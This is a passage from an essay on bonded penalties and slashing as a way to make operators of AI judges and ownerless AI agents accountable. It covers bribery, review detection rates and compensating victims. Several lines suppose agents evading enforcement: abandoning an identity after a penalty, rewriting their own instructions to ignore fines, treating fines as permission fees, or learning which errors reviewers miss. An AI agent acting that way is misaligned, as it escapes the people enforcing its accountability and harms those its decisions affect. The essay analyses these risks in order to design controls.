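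The result is strong evidence about small fines in this setting, because Gneezy and Rustichini assigned the fine at random and the centres always noticed who was late. It is not evidence against large bonds, and they think a very large fine would probably have stopped parents from coming late.

The closest parallel in bonded verdicts is UMA's 0.1% penalty. A voter with $10,000 staked may see the $10 penalty as the price of voting for an answer they have bet on. Operators might also infer from a published slashing schedule that nothing worse will happen to them, so a platform should keep the power to expel them. This effect is probably weaker for companies, which are used to treating penalties as costs. It could matter more on Kleros, where some jurors may have refused bribes because they wanted the project to succeed. A small fine for accepting a bribe could make the choice seem purely financial.

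### Alston's proposal

All of these penalties fell on identifiable people or firms. In *Whom Do You Sue?*, Eric Alston of the University of Wyoming considers AI agents for which no such person or firm can be identified. An agent's owner may be anonymous, out of a court's reach or unable to pay, according to the abstract published by Solum (2026) in *Alston on Bonded Penalties for AI Agents*. Harm may also come from the interaction of many agents, none of which did anything harmful alone.

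Alston proposes making cover a condition of the credential that an agent needs to operate. The venue where the agent does business would hold the capital and have a priority claim on it. The capital would be forfeited automatically when defined triggers occurred, and the agent could also lose its credential and therefore its access. The cover would extend to harm suffered by third parties, including diffuse harm from interactions between agents. Alston acknowledges that each element has precedents and presents the combination as new.

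In the escrow example, the AI court would be the venue. An operator would have to deposit money before it could register, and a reversed verdict could cost it both the deposit and its registration. The court would hold the deposit, which would prevent the problem found in Dria's contract, where operators could withdraw their stakes at any time. Expulsion would also be a stronger penalty, provided that a banned operator couldn't easily get a new credential under another name.

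Cover for third parties is harder to design. If a bank relies on a wrong verdict and lends to the freelancer, it is fairly clear which operator's bond should pay. But thousands of agents could each make a reasonable trade and together cause a crash, and the rules must specify whose money to take when no single agent did anything wrong.

Alston argues that a bond affects an agent's decisions more directly than a lawsuit because the loss is immediate, follows from a fixed rule and comes from resources the agent controls. The paper cites blockchains and high-volume commercial venues as places where such penalties have already been tested in practice. The blockchain experience offers limited reassurance, because most slashing there has punished accidents that software could prove, which is much easier than punishing a bad judgement.

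Alston deliberately does not name an optimal bond, because an optimising agent, or the process that adjusts it, will take any penalty into account. Agents may adapt to a rule faster and more completely than people do. For example, if operators learned which mistakes reviewers miss, a bond based on the old detection rate would be too small, and a figure written into law would soon be out of date.

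This is a good argument against setting one amount for every court, and Alston expects lasting differences between settings to be beneficial. But each court still has to choose an amount, and operators may prefer the court with the lowest. A minimum tied to the money in dispute would limit that competition without fixing every detail.

Kolt (2026) argues more broadly that incentive design, monitoring and enforcement might not work on AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. Automatic forfeiture can keep up with a fast agent, but it doesn't make the agent's decisions easier to understand, so it may be hard to write a trigger that catches misconduct without penalizing honest work.

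Cowen and Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, consider requiring agents with no traceable owner to hold capital. They describe an "incidence problem", in which the thing that makes a decision may not be the thing that pays for it. An agent is a script that calls one or more models, and it can change its model or memory. It might abandon an identity after a penalty or rewrite its own instructions to ignore fines. Cowen and Pearson also worry that an agent could treat a fine as a fee for permission to behave badly, as parents in Haifa apparently did when day-care centres fined them for collecting their children late. They expect capital requirements to work best on agents that are already inclined to follow the rules.

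In the reply *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents*, Broughel points out that nobody can impose a requirement directly on an agent that has no owner. The law has to work through the companies the agent needs, such as computing providers and payment firms. Agents with private hardware or stolen credentials could still escape, but Broughel notes that financial regulation has the same weakness and is still useful. An AI court has an easier task than a regulator of all agents, because it can refuse to appoint any operator without a bond.

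### Whose money is at risk

The operator of an ordinary AI judge pays the penalty for a wrong verdict. The model loses nothing, so a bond can improve verdicts only through the operator's choices. The operator can pay for a better model, run more checks or strengthen its security. It can't repair a flaw that only the model's developer understands, but it can switch models or ask the developer to share the loss.

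Shavell's discussion of liability for other people's actions helps decide who else should pay. Making another party liable reduces risk if that party has money at stake and can control what the injurer does. A parent company usually meets both conditions, and a model developer often does too, at least for flaws in the model. Someone who has only lent tokens to an operator has little control, since they can at most move the tokens elsewhere.

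Delegated money can therefore leave an operator with little to lose, even if the platform can slash all of it. Suppose a $5,000 bond consists of $500 from the operator and $4,500 from outside backers, who cannot recover their losses from the operator. If review catches half of all wrong verdicts, an operator that takes a $2,000 bribe expects to lose only $250 of its own money. The backers expect to lose $2,250 and receive none of the bribe.

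*AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) proposes bonds designed to shift losses to investors. These bonds are securities, not deposits, and are modeled on catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a specified disaster occurs. A developer with a riskier AI system would have to offer investors a higher return, so it would have a reason to make the system safer before anything went wrong. This could work for risks that investors can measure, such as a model's error rate. It would do little about a secret bribe, because investors could not demand a higher return for a risk they didn't know about.

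### What the wronged person gets

An operator loses the same amount whether its bond goes to the victim, to a challenger or is destroyed, so the direct deterrent is the same in each case. Only the first compensates the person harmed by the wrong verdict. EigenAI pays challengers and judges and may destroy what is left, and UMA gives the money to the winning voters. Shavell treats compensation as a separate problem from deterrence and suggests that victims might need their own insurance or a public fund.

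Deterring bribes and compensating clients also require bonds of different sizes. A $4,221 bond is large enough to deter a $2,000 bribe, but it would repay only 42% of a client's $10,000 loss. If review caught only a tenth of wrong verdicts, the bond would have to be $21,105 to deter the same bribe, more than twice the loss. Paying all of that to the client would make a wrong verdict more profitable for the client than a right one, and some clients might try to provoke one. It would be better to pay victims no more than they lost and use the rest to reward challengers and fund future checks.

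The oil industry has the same gap between deterrence and compensation. The Texas requirement improved producers' behaviour, but ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* reports that the money set aside in 15 states would cover less than 2% of the projected clean-up cost. That cost would be $151.3 billion if governments had to do all the work.

Reversing a wrong verdict is usually better than compensating for it. If the $10,000 stays in escrow until the last appeal is over, the client can get it all back, and the bond only has to cover the cost of the dispute. At the returns on staked ether used earlier, waiting two more weeks costs an honest freelancer about $18 to $28. But some harm can't be undone. A shop that an AI judge wrongly removes from an online marketplace loses its customers while it appeals. Cowen and Pearson give a more extreme example, an agent that publishes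 someone's psychiatric records, which no payment can make private again.

The client may also want to know why the verdict was wrong. Slashing alone doesn't show whether the cause was a misreading, a skipped check or a bribe. An operator could publish the clauses and evidence behind each verdict before anyone disputes it, so that the client can challenge specific points and the reviewer can answer them. Automatic forfeiture doesn't come with an explanation, so the court still needs a person who can explain the error and has the power to return the $10,000.
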